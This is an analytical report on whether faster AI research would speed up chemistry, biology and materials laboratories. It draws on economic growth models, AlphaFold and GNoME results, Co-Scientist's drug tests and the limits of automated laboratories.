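Laboratories face the same limits on dividing work, and the formula for thinking and equipment fits both kinds of research. The strongest reason to expect them to differ is that AI research can reduce the computing its own experiments need. A method that halves the computing needed to train a model also halves the computing needed for later tests on models of the same ability, so a company can run more of them on the chips it already has. Chemistry has some discoveries of this kind, such as a better instrument or a quicker procedure, but most new catalysts and materials do not shorten the next reaction. AI research loses much of this advantage if useful experiments must grow along with the largest models.

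Chips are also more flexible than laboratory equipment. The same cluster can test a language model in the morning and an image model in the afternoon, whereas a mouse facility can't measure crystals. A manager can also reassign idle chips to another team without moving any hardware. More general laboratory equipment would help. One of Forethought's interviewees thought that in fields such as robotics, protein folding and fusion, the best use of abundant AI thinking might be to design laboratories that produce physical results much faster. The interviewee suggested that these laboratories might look very different from ones with human staff.

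Finally, computers can copy the results of AI research exactly. If one AI agent writes a faster training program, every other agent can run the same code minutes later, and a trained model works the same way on another machine of the same type. A biologist who receives a colleague's procedure still has to obtain the cells and chemicals, learn the technique and test whether it works in her laboratory.

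## How faster AI software would reach other fields of research

Faster progress in AI software can reach a chemistry or biology laboratory by five main routes. The most direct is a more capable general model, which can read papers, plan experiments and write analysis code in almost any field. A laboratory can start using it on the day the developer releases it. Cheaper models also help. If a developer halves the computing needed for each answer, a biology group with a fixed budget can screen twice as many candidate molecules by computer, though this is of little use if the group already has more candidates than it can test.

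AI also helps scientists build specialised tools such as AlphaFold. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, describe AI as a technology for developing other technologies. They divide research into choosing a question, generating ideas, designing what to test, and testing. They multiply the productivity of these stages to get the productivity of science, so an improvement at any one stage raises the total in proportion. They see the greatest potential so far at the design stage, and expect more from AI in biology, where data are plentiful, than in physics, where the puzzling observations that lead to new theories are scarce. They also assume that human judgement will remain essential for about ten years, so in their account the gains depend on how many scientists learn to use the tools well.

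Better chips speed up every kind of computation, including simulations of molecules, but they take years to design and manufacture. The last route is through funding: if AI makes the economy larger, governments and companies can spend more on research of all kinds. Of the five routes, only this one directly pays for more laboratory space, and Erdil and Barnett expect it to matter most.

### A growth model with separate kinds of research

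Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, put several of these routes into one economic model. Its economy produces goods and carries out research on AI software, on computer hardware, and on everything else, which the model treats as a single sector of general research. Progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth is explosive if the growth rate itself keeps rising, which happens when

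f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1 − α)β_A) > 1

Each *f* is the share of a sector's tasks that AI does. The letter Y stands for the production of goods, S for software research, H for hardware research and A for general research. Each β measures how quickly advances get harder to find in one kind of research. Labour's share of national income is 1 − α, which is about 0.6.

To see what the sum measures, suppose the AI workforce grows by 1%, counting both the number of AI workers and how good they are. If AI does all software research, research effort also grows by 1%, and with a β of 1 the software becomes 1% better. That makes the AI workforce another 1% larger. Better hardware enlarges the workforce in the same way. General research and automated production enlarge it by raising output, which buys more chips. Investment adds to the effect of general research, because when technology improves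 by 1%, the economy also builds more machines and factories, and output eventually rises by 1/0.6, or 1.67%.

If these returns add up to more than the original 1%, each round of growth is larger than the one before. The same thing happens when a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker and a faint hum builds into a howl.

In the central example, AI does all software research but only 5% of the tasks elsewhere:

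| Sector | Share of tasks AI does | β | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software research | 100% | about 1 | 1.00 |
| Hardware research | 5% | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Production of goods | 5% | none | 0.05 |
| General research | 5% | 3.1 | 0.03 |
| Total | | | 1.33 |

Fully automating software research alone brings the sum to 1.0, exactly the threshold, so growth would be fast but would not keep accelerating. Adding the 5% automation in the other sectors raises it clearly above 1. The sum also passes 1 without full automation of software research if AI does 13% of the tasks in all four sectors, 17% in software and hardware research, or 20% in hardware research alone.

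Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. Within six years, its central example reaches a singularity, the date at which simulated output becomes infinite. Ord's objection to infinities applies here too, since chips and AI models take some minimum time to make. The result is more useful as a sign of how soon growth might become extremely fast.

The result would hold even if returns to software research were somewhat lower than assumed. A β of 1 corresponds to returns to research effort, *r*, of 1, which is already below the central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 that Chan and colleagues use. With 5% automation elsewhere, *r* for software could fall to about 0.67 before the sum dropped below 1. Ho and Whitfill cut their estimates by two thirds to account for scarce computing power, which, if correct, would put *r* between 0.4 and 0.63 and the sum below 1. But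 their adjustment assumes a fixed stock of chips, and in this model the economy keeps buying more.

### What the condition implies for laboratories

General research contributes little to the sum because its β is high. Even if AI did all of it, the contribution would be only 0.54. In this model, an economy could therefore grow explosively while AI had taken over very little of chemistry and biology. Fast growth in AI and in the economy would not show that the laboratory sciences had sped up nearly as much.

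The same values give a rough idea of how much progress would carry over to other fields. Suppose the AI workforce grows a thousandfold. With 5% of hardware research automated, hardware eventually becomes 5.6 times as good (1,000 to the power 0.05/0.2). With 5% of general research automated, general technology becomes only 12% better. If AI did half of general research, technology would become about three times as good, and if AI did all of it, about nine times. These figures don't show how long the improvements would take. Even a 12% improvement is worth having, since it equals 14 years of American productivity growth at 0.8% a year. But the carry-over depends mostly on how much of the work in other fields AI can do, and much less on how good AI software becomes.

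Erdil and Barnett thought reasoning alone was enough for six of the medical scientist's 14 tasks, so 5% is low on a generous count. But AI may not take over every task it can do, and those six tasks may not make up 43% of the work.

The condition has no separate term for experimental inputs such as furnaces, mice or microscope time. A slow experiment can enter only as a task that AI doesn't do, which lowers f_A, or as a reason why advances are hard to find, which raises β_A. β_A probably already includes some of this slowness, because any estimate based on past research comes from scientists who had to run experiments. But the condition can't represent a laboratory with a thousand times as many ideas and the same number of benches. It also averages across fields as different as pure mathematics and crop breeding. It is therefore much better suited to judging whether the whole economy would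 accelerate than whether cell biology would keep up with AI research.

### Why hardware counts for so much

A β of 0.2 means that each doubling of cumulative research effort has doubled the quality of chips about five times. This return is far higher than in any other sector of the model, so automating even a small part of hardware research adds a lot to the sum. Without the hardware term, the sum in the central example would be 1.08, barely above the threshold.

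Forethought reached a similar figure a year earlier. Its *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) examines whether each of three feedback loops would be enough on its own to make AI progress accelerate. In the software loop, AI improves AI software. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips and more chip factories.

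| Feedback loop | Estimated *r* | Chance that it sustains acceleration by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Around 1, possibly slightly higher | About 50% |
| Chip technology | About 4 | About 65% |
| Chip production | Above 1 | About 80% |

The chip technology estimate starts from a historical *r* of about 5 for all the inputs to hardware research. Forethought lowers this to 3 by assuming human thinking makes up 60% of those inputs, then doubles it because better chips also allow developers to train more capable models. It then reduces the figure to about 4 to allow for the easiest discoveries running out. The odds are lower than one might expect from an *r* of 4 because experts think present chip designs are approaching physical limits.

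For chip production, the argument is that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots. If the robots also improve robot technology at all, output more than doubles, unless raw materials become much harder to extract. Forethought gives a 75% chance that software and chip technology together would sustain acceleration, and 90% for all three loops combined. These rough guesses leave out regulation and other human decisions to slow things down. They also don't provide independent support for the 2026 model, because they draw on early mathematical work by Halperin and Houlden, who co-wrote it. A 50% chance that the software loop accelerates is compatible with Davidson's 10–40% chance of a software intelligence explosion, which would require a 100,000-fold gain in under a year.

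Forethought treats chip technology as virtual, meaning that better AI leads directly to better chip designs. This is reasonable for circuit layout, which engineers draw and simulate on computers, but much less so for the work of companies such as TSMC, which manufactures chips, and ASML, which builds the machines that print them. A new manufacturing process has to work on real silicon, so engineers must make and measure test wafers. Some of the research with the largest effect on the sum therefore depends on laboratory work, and if experiments slow it down, AI progress would also be slower than in the model.

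Past returns may not last either. Chips have long improved in an industry that could keep building larger and more expensive factories, so that record can't show what would happen if a million AI engineers designed chips while the factories stayed the same.

### Weak links

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, the Stanford economists whose small estimates of the effects of automation came up earlier, model the economy as a chain in which every task is needed. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, which makes the tasks strong complements. If AI becomes infinitely good at tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy, output rises by a factor of

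(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1%. AI that did half of all paid work with infinite productivity would take over about a third of the economy, and output would rise by 18%. With σ at 0.5 the gain would be 50%, and if σ were 1 it would be infinite.

Jones and Tonetti cite the share of income that businesses pay for computers as evidence for a low elasticity. That share has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, although computing power has grown enormously. By the reasoning Whitfill and Wu applied to AI companies' spending, a falling share for an input that keeps getting cheaper suggests that it can't easily replace other inputs.

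In the full model, new ideas make machines more productive, firms automate more tasks, and the extra output pays for more ideas. Jones and Tonetti run two versions. In the one based on American private business since 1950, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, and economic growth rises only from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be at constant growth (19% in an earlier draft). In the version based on the computer industry, machines improve 9.5 points a year faster than people, and growth passes 6% by 2030 and nearly reaches 10% by 2040. Incomes then become infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person.

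The last few tasks that machines can't do would then limit growth. If machines became infinitely good at 95% of tasks but could never do the other 5%, output would rise 3.6-fold. After that, growth would fall to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5%, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) gives an example from research. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

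The weakest part of the calibration is its record of past automation. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to get the share of tasks that machines did in each period. If automation actually proceeded half as fast as those answers imply, the minimum gap between machines and people in private business shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. They call the March 2026 version of their paper preliminary and warn that its numbers may change.

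In this model, research uses the same mix of goods and services as the rest of the economy, so it has the same weak links. A laboratory therefore takes as long to automate as a car factory. Dominic Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model has a single stock of ideas and doesn't separate ideas about AI from other ideas. The model therefore assumes that AI can't improve itself first and other fields later, so it can't be used to test whether that would happen.

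### People and machines within one field

Benjamin Jones applies the weak-links idea to one field at a time in a paper for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference. In his model, a laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines, which include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. The pace of research depends on the share of tasks that machines do, how well they do them, and how strongly the slowest tasks hold back the rest.

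A small improvement in machines speeds up research in proportion to their share of the research budget. That share is about a third in the United States, so machines that are 1% better make research about 0.33% faster. As under Amdahl's law, further improvements add less and less, so in the long run it matters much more how many human tasks AI takes over. If machines are infinitely productive and AI takes over a quarter of human tasks, research goes at most 4 times as fast. If AI takes over 90%, the limit is 225 times. For research to go ten times as fast, AI has to take over at least about half of human tasks, however intelligent it is. If it takes over 60%, machines would also have to become 100 times as productive, but if it takes over 80%, a tenfold improvement would be enough.

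One field could easily see the gain of 4 and another the gain of 225. Benjamin Jones expects enormous gains in fields where nearly all the work is thinking, such as pure mathematics or software design, and perhaps modest ones where experiments are a large part of the work, such as drug development and particle physics. He doesn't estimate what share of the work each makes up in actual fields.

Even these limits overstate how much laboratory research could speed up, because they assume that microscopes and buildings become infinitely productive along with AI. Suppose only half of the spending on machines goes on things that AI can improve. If AI takes over no new tasks, the limit is 1.44 times today's pace. If it takes over 90% of the human tasks, the instruments become the bottleneck, and the same formula gives a limit of about 18 times today's pace instead of 225.

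Benjamin Jones also describes a "double bottleneck", in which slow tasks hold back each field and slow fields hold back any goal that depends on many of them. A longer life, for instance, requires progress against cancer, heart disease and dementia, so a tenfold faster pace in one of them would help much less than it seems. He thinks much smaller gains would still be important. If productivity grew 2.6% a year instead of 1.8%, living standards would rise about fiftyfold in 150 years.

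### The assumption that divides the models

The two growth models are more alike than their results suggest. Jones and Tonetti's figures for how quickly ideas get harder to find imply a β of 3, almost the same as the 3.1 that Davidson and colleagues use for general research. Both models also produce explosive growth if machines take over the remaining tasks soon enough. They differ mainly in how soon that happens. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* projects the pace of automation from history, while the central example of Davidson and colleagues starts with software research already fully automated. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and innovation, identifies the same difference.

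The pace of automation matters because automating a small share of tasks may add little to research effort. If tasks are neither strong complements nor easy substitutes, as in the simple condition for explosive growth, a thousandfold larger AI workforce doing 5% of the tasks in hardware research raises research effort there by 41%, and a larger workforce would raise it further. If tasks are strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, even infinitely productive AI doing tasks worth 5% of the total would give only a one-time increase of 2%.

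Davidson and colleagues answer that bottlenecks don't overturn their result as long as the automation of tasks advances fast enough. Their answer is sound under that condition, because each limit applies only to a given set of human tasks. If AI keeps taking over tasks, research may never stay at one limit for long. In Benjamin Jones's formula, the limit on research speed is 9 when AI does half of the human tasks, 225 when it does 90%, and 22,500 when it does 99%.

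History gives little reason to expect such a pace. According to figures that Jones and Tonetti got from ChatGPT, machines did 33% of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. The share of tasks left to people therefore halved about every 40 years, and at that rate it would take more than 130 years to automate 90% of the tasks that remain. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) rejects this kind of projection and expects economic growth of at least 30% by 2040, because it predicts that automation will come earlier than Charles Jones is willing to imagine. Recent progress in coding makes a faster pace plausible for software, but it is much weaker evidence about tasks that involve handling cells or repairing a furnace.

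Coey also objects that new ideas in Jones and Tonetti's model help all tasks in a fixed pattern, while companies have strong reasons to direct research at whatever is holding them back. A chemical company with millions of AI researchers and a long queue for its reactors would probably put many of those researchers to work on designing faster reactors. Their designs would have to join the same queue for testing, at least until the first improved reactor was running.

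## How far computation can replace laboratory experiments

A laboratory that can't run experiments faster may still be able to run fewer of them. If computers could work out some results in advance, or a good enough reasoner didn't need those results, research now limited by laboratory work would be limited partly by computing power and would speed up along with AI. Much of the disagreement about the laboratory sciences is about how many experiments can be avoided in these ways.

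### Trading thought for experiments

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, think computation can replace much laboratory experimentation. Their online supplement to the book, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, answers the objection that slow experiments would hold such an AI back. They accept that, as in Amdahl's law, once thinking is fast enough, waiting for results takes up most of the time. But they argue that better thinking also reduces the need for experiments.

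They list several ways computation could replace or speed up laboratory experiments. Old data may already contain the answer. Many quick, unreliable tests run side by side may be as good as one slow, reliable test. A fast thinker can combine several experiments into one, because she can quickly separate the mixed results. She can also invent quicker equipment. For example, a laboratory might make one bacterium that produces every drug an AI wants to try, instead of synthesising each drug separately. When a test would take too long, she can sometimes build a device that works whatever the answer is.

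Combining experiments can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 molecules kills a bacterium. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 tests on average. A chemist could give each molecule a different ten-digit binary number and prepare ten mixtures, the first containing every molecule whose first digit is 1, the second every molecule whose second digit is 1, and so on. She could then work out the right molecule's number from which mixtures kill the bacterium, so ten tests are enough, and all ten can run on the same day. But even a perfect reasoner could not guarantee success with fewer than ten yes-or-no tests unless she already knew something about the molecules. The method fails if the molecules react with one another in the mixture.

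Yudkowsky and Soares also give historical examples, including Einstein's general theory of relativity. Astronomers tested it on new data during an eclipse in 1919, but careful thinkers could already tell that it was right because it explained a drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong. However, Einstein had precise data on a system that obeys simple laws, and cell biologists rarely have either. Thought alone could not have recovered what was missing from Amodei's protein measurements.

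The Human Genome Project, another of their examples, finished two years ahead of its 15-year schedule. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods and equipment, which shows that people can reduce a bottleneck by working on it. But the whole project ran only 1.15 times as fast as planned, and researchers still had to read the genome. Space probes are a better example of thought replacing experiments. Software engineers test constantly because tests are quick and inexpensive. Probe designers instead spend years getting the design right before launch, which is possible partly because the physics of spaceflight is so well understood.

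Computation can reduce laboratory work by predicting experimental results from earlier ones, calculating them from the laws of physics, or picking out the experiments most worth running.

### Predicting the shapes of proteins

AlphaFold is the best-known case of a computer replacing an experiment. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold predicts this shape from the order of the amino acids, which biologists can read cheaply from DNA. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026). In a contest held every two years, entrants predict structures that laboratories have solved but not yet released. The winners' average score rarely passed 40 out of 100 before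 2018. In 2020, the second version of AlphaFold scored nearly 90, which is about as accurate as an experiment.

AlphaFold learned to predict protein structures by training on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures that laboratories have solved experimentally since the 1970s. The archive covers roughly 130,000 different proteins, which would cost about $13 billion to solve at $100,000 each. AlphaFold also compares related proteins across many species for clues about which amino acids lie close together.

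By July 2022, Google DeepMind had released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. Hill and Stein found that laboratories still solved about as many structures as before, which suggests that the predictions had not replaced experiments. For over 60% of the structures submitted near the end of the study period, researchers had collected the data after the first predictions came out, so laboratories weren't just finishing old projects.

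Structural biologists may still do these experiments partly out of habit, since they have trained for years in them. But the predictions also don't give them everything they need. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 proteins suggesting that roughly 10% of the amino acids AlphaFold places with very high confidence are in the wrong position. AlphaFold also usually predicts a protein's default shape, while a drug designer may need its shape with a drug attached.

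Laboratories used AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures to make their experiments easier. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method of determining these structures, a researcher fires X-rays at a protein crystal and works backwards from the resulting pattern to the structure. Starting from the structure of a similar protein helps. When no similar protein's structure had been solved, researchers who reported a starting model were using an AlphaFold prediction more than half the time by early 2024.

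The predictions also led to new experiments elsewhere. Basic research on proteins without an earlier structure rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. For example, biologists studying fertilisation in zebrafish used a predicted structure to hypothesise that three sperm proteins together recognise a protein on the egg, then tested this in the laboratory. Hill and Stein found no similar rise in early drug research over three years, although their data are noisy and miss much of what drug companies do.

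Researchers disagree about whether AlphaFold has broadened the search for new structures. Mohnen and Gans (2026) estimate in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* that it increased the number of experimental structures by 41% for proteins it could predict fully and confidently. The increase came from follow-up work on proteins that laboratories had already solved, while the number of first structures did not rise. This is compatible with the flat total in Hill and Stein's data, because Mohnen and Gans compare well-predicted proteins with poorly predicted ones, and more work on one group can mean less on the other. Sun, Choi and Yin, however, analysed 245,396 structures and found that AlphaFold shifted attention towards more novel proteins.

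The Innovation Growth Lab, a research group that studies innovation policy, also found more exploration. Google DeepMind, which supported the study, says the study suggests that researchers who used AlphaFold submitted over 40% more novel structures. But the group found only moderate and mixed effects on patents, clinical articles and research on disease.

### Predicting how cells respond

Drug developers would also like to predict how a living cell responds to a change in a gene's activity, because this would help them find the genes behind a disease. Several groups have trained large AI models on data from millions of cells to make such predictions. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven models. One task was to predict the effect of activating two genes together, given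 the effect of each gene alone. None of the models did this better than a simple method that added the two effects.

Part of the problem may be how researchers score such models. Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, argued that common measures favour a model that only predicts the average response, and that some models beat simple baselines on better measures. But a model must do much more than beat an average before biologists can skip the experiment.

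Predicting how cells respond to a treatment is harder than predicting protein shapes. A protein often has one main shape, whereas a cell's response depends on its type, its surroundings, the dose and the time of measurement. The same number of experiments therefore covers far less of what a model has to learn.

### Calculating from the laws of physics

A calculation from physical laws can work even where nobody has collected much data. In principle, quantum mechanics determines how any group of atoms behaves, but exact solutions require too much computation for all but small systems, so chemists use approximations. The most common one for crystals is density functional theory, which estimates the energy of an arrangement of atoms. A crystal is stable if its atoms couldn't reach a lower energy by forming other compounds.

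Google DeepMind's GNoME system combines these calculations with machine learning. A neural network estimated which candidate crystals would be stable, density functional theory checked the promising ones, and the network learned from the results. All of this ran on computers. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant et al., 2023) reported 2.2 million crystals that appeared stable when compared with known materials. About 381,000 remained stable when also compared with one another. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals. This supports the predictions but doesn't give a success rate, because nobody had tried to make most of the others.

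In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri (2024) found "scant evidence" of compounds on the list that were at once new, credible and useful. Thousands of the predicted crystals contain scarce radioactive elements such as promethium. Others have similar metal atoms arranged in a regular order, when in a real crystal they would probably mix at random.

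The calculation also describes only a perfect crystal at absolute zero, and chemists may have no practical way to make a crystal that it predicts to be stable. Some useful materials are unstable by this test. Diamond, for example, has slightly more energy than graphite under ordinary conditions, yet diamonds last for billions of years. GNoME's predictions are therefore suggestions for what to try, and researchers still have to make each material and measure its properties.

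Simulation can replace more physical testing when engineers know the equations and have enough computing power to solve them. In *A new golden age of discovery*, a Google DeepMind essay, Griffin, Wallace and colleagues (2024) describe an AI system that learned to control the shape of the plasma, or electrically charged gas, in a simulated fusion reactor. Simulators are especially useful for this because real reactors are so scarce. Construction of ITER, an international fusion reactor, began in 2013, but its plasma experiments won't start until the mid-2030s at the earliest. Griffin and colleagues still expect that simulations will often guide physical experiments rather than replace them.

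### Choosing better experiments

Computer predictions that help choose experiments can be wrong fairly often and still be useful. AlphaMissense, another Google DeepMind model, covers 71 million possible single-letter changes in human DNA that alter a protein. It classifies 57% as probably harmless and 32% as probably harmful, so geneticists can start with the most likely causes of disease.

The most useful experiment is often one for which rival explanations predict different results. If two theories of how a drug works both predict that a high dose will kill the cell, testing a high dose does little to show which is right. The AI system in *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) keeps several possible explanations, looks for experiments where their predictions differ, and revises the explanations after each result.

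In Google's Co-Scientist, AI agents propose research hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament of debates. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) points out that Co-Scientist has no step for designing experiments to distinguish between rival explanations, and that scientists test its hypotheses outside the system.

Co-Scientist's most famous result concerns pieces of DNA that spread antibiotic resistance between species of bacteria. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade finding out how these pieces reach so many species. When Penadés gave Co-Scientist the problem, it returned five explanations within two days. The top one matched his team's unpublished answer, that the DNA travels in particles that use tails from different viruses to enter different bacteria. According to Google DeepMind, having this idea at the start would have saved the team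 years.

But much of the team's ten years went on finding evidence for the hypothesis, and Co-Scientist did not do that work in its two days. Without that evidence, the hypothesis would have been one of five guesses. Co-Scientist also didn't have to find a question worth asking, because the team chose one it had already explored, as Imperial College London explains in *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*. The team had also published part of the answer in 2023, in a paper on how one family of these DNA elements spreads by taking tails from viruses.

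Co-Scientist's drug suggestions provide a different kind of test because researchers later tried them in the laboratory. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports two sets of tests on leukaemia cells. *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for drugs against the build-up of scar tissue in the liver. Co-Scientist proposed three biological targets, and Gary Peltz, a Stanford scientist, chose two others from the literature. The team then tested drugs for each target on organoids, tiny pieces of liver tissue grown in a dish.

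| Test | Tried | Worked in the dish |
|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia: experts picked from Co-Scientist's top 30 suggestions | 5 drugs | 3 |
| Leukaemia: suggestions with no earlier laboratory evidence | 3 drugs | 1 |
| Liver fibrosis: Co-Scientist's choices | 3 targets | 2 |
| Liver fibrosis: Peltz's choices | 2 targets | 0 |

Chance could easily explain the difference in the liver test. If two of five targets work, and three of the five are assigned to the AI at random, the AI gets both working targets 30% of the time. The test also compared Co-Scientist with only one expert. In *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?*, Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics objects that the successful drugs were already known to reduce fibrosis. Peltz replies that his own choices had even more evidence behind them and failed. Google partly funded the tests, and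 several of its employees co-wrote the paper.

Success in laboratory tests doesn't show that a drug will work as a treatment. Guan and colleagues note that many drugs for liver fibrosis looked promising in early tests but failed in patients. Binimetinib, one of the leukaemia drugs that succeeded in the laboratory, had shown limited benefit in an earlier trial when doctors gave it alone to patients whose disease had returned or resisted treatment. Gottweis and colleagues call their laboratory tests preliminary. Choosing better drugs to test also doesn't shorten each test. The liver organoids took about three weeks to grow, regardless of who chose the drug.

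AI could save some laboratory time by rejecting weak ideas early. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) proposes that AI agents should search for ways a claim could fail, instead of building the most persuasive case for it. Scientists have long known they should do this, but it takes a lot of their time, which agents could greatly reduce.

### Learning from slow and noisy results

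AI might become much better at choosing experiments and predicting their results if it could practise, as it has with mathematics and programming. Practice with automatically checked answers, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, has driven recent reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, according to *Apodex Discovery* (2026). A program that checks one answer per second can check 86,400 a day.

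Models get much less practice of this kind in biology. Zitnik and colleagues (2026) explain in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that each test there is slow, costly and only partly informative. If a round of experiments takes a month, a laboratory can complete 12 rounds a year. Even if it ran 1,000 tests in each round, the model would have only 12 chances a year to try something new in response to the results.

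A failed laboratory experiment may also reveal little about what went wrong. If a drug does not work in mice, the idea behind it may have been wrong, the dose too low or the mice a poor model of the disease. A proof checker, by contrast, can point to the faulty step in a formal proof.

Experiments also give wrong answers. Suppose a test wrongly approves a share *a* of bad ideas and wrongly rejects a share *b* of good ones. If a share *p* of a model's ideas are good, the share that passes the test is

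*a* + (1 − *a* − *b*) × *p*

If *a* is 10% and *b* is 20%, improving a model's *p* by ten percentage points raises its pass rate by only seven. Detecting the improvement then takes about twice as many tests as it would without these errors. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes ways to correct for such errors and tests them mainly on mathematics. Running twice as many tests is easy when each takes a second, but a serious burden when each takes a month. Laboratory errors can also be hard to average out, because one contaminated chemical may spoil a whole batch of tests.

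*Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) points out that even a slow experiment provides a standard of success. The value of some new scientific concepts becomes clear only through the theories and technologies later developed from them, so there may be no test that could reward an AI system for inventing such a concept today.

One response is to look for biological problems that can be tested more quickly. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) uses aptamers, short strands of DNA or RNA that bind to a chosen target. Laboratories can make them chemically, without growing cells. The paper reports that AI agents could guide several rounds of design and testing.

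### Whether skill at code and mathematics carries over

Slow feedback would matter less if models that became good at code and mathematics also became good at judging laboratory work. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) found some evidence that they do. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model known for mathematics and code, correctly answered 43.8% of the test's practical questions about problems in virology laboratories, while expert virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. GPT-5's improvements to a DNA-cloning procedure, described earlier, also suggest that general models can give useful laboratory advice.

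But the virology questions had answers that other experts already knew, and choosing an experiment is harder when nobody knows the result. In *Towards AI Scientists that learn from the lab* (2026), the drug-discovery company Owkin gave AI agents the results of gene-knockout experiments one round at a time. The agents found nearly three times as many genes that produced an effect as random choice did (166 to 185% more). That shows they could learn from laboratory results, but biologists don't choose genes at random, so the comparison doesn't show whether the agents would do better than people.

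The expert ratings of Co-Scientist were less striking than its laboratory results. Gottweis and colleagues asked experts to rank the proposals of four AI systems on 11 research problems. Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, but random ranking would average 2.5. Its hypotheses scored higher in its own tournaments as it used more computing time. AI agents judge those tournaments, so higher scores aren't direct evidence of more success in the laboratory.

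Models may also lack some of the knowledge that good laboratory judgement requires. Scientists often don't publish failed experiments, and Gottweis and colleagues say Co-Scientist has little access to negative results. Much practical skill also goes unpublished, such as knowing how to get a particular cell line to grow, an example Google DeepMind gives. Laboratories can write down some of this knowledge as instructions for AI agents, but only after someone has learned it through laboratory work.

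### What a field needs before computation can stand in for the bench

AlphaFold had unusually good conditions. The problem was well defined, and laboratories had already determined the structures of more than 100,000 proteins and stored them in one archive. A blind contest showed how well its predictions worked on new proteins. AlphaFold also gives a confidence score for each part of a structure, which helps biologists decide when they still need an experiment. Griffin and colleagues look for similar conditions when they choose scientific problems for AI, including plenty of data and a clear measure of success. Known physical laws can make up for missing data only when the calculations are accurate and practical to run, as they are for some engineering problems but not yet for a whole cell.

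Predictions also have to be very reliable before researchers can use several in a row without checking them. If a conclusion depends on five independent predictions and each is right 90% of the time, all five are right only 59% of the time. If each is right 99% of the time, all five are right 95% of the time.

Most areas of biology and chemistry have no archive as large and consistent as the Protein Data Bank. Building one would require more experiments at first, even if fewer were needed later. Laboratories may not choose the most useful experiments on their own because, as Mohnen and Gans point out, a structure very different from any known one can be valuable for training later AI systems while bringing little benefit to the laboratory that solves it. The Protein Data Bank took about 50 years to reach its present size. How soon other fields could build something similar depends partly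 on how fast their laboratories can work.

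## How much faster automated laboratories can run

An automated laboratory, also called a self-driving laboratory, uses robots to run experiments and software to choose some or all of the next ones. Some builders say their laboratories make discoveries up to 100 times as fast as conventional ones. Published projects show very large increases in the number of experiments, but smaller and less certain reductions in the time a project takes.

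### The closed loop

In a closed loop, software proposes an experiment, robots carry it out, and the result updates the software's model before the next proposal. *Self-driving laboratories to autonomously navigate the protein fitness landscape* (Rapp, Bremer and Romero, 2024) describes SAMPLE, which uses such a loop to find enzymes that withstand heat. A statistical model predicts the heat tolerance of every enzyme the laboratory could make, with a margin of uncertainty. The software ranks enzymes by the prediction plus the margin, so that it also tests enzymes whose tolerance is uncertain. An enzyme predicted to tolerate 57 °C, give or take 8, ranks above one predicted to tolerate 60 °C, give or take 2. The software also marks down enzymes that probably won't work at all. Robots then join ready-made pieces of DNA into a gene, copy it, make the protein and heat it to find the temperature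 at which it stops working.

An automated laboratory can save human labour, run day and night, run many experiments at once, and choose experiments well enough to need fewer rounds. Saving labour may also lead to better-designed experiments. Reshma Shetty, a co-founder of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, says in Yellowstone Public Radio's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* that she used to rush the design of an experiment to leave time for pipetting. Now she spends longer on the design, and robots do the pipetting overnight.

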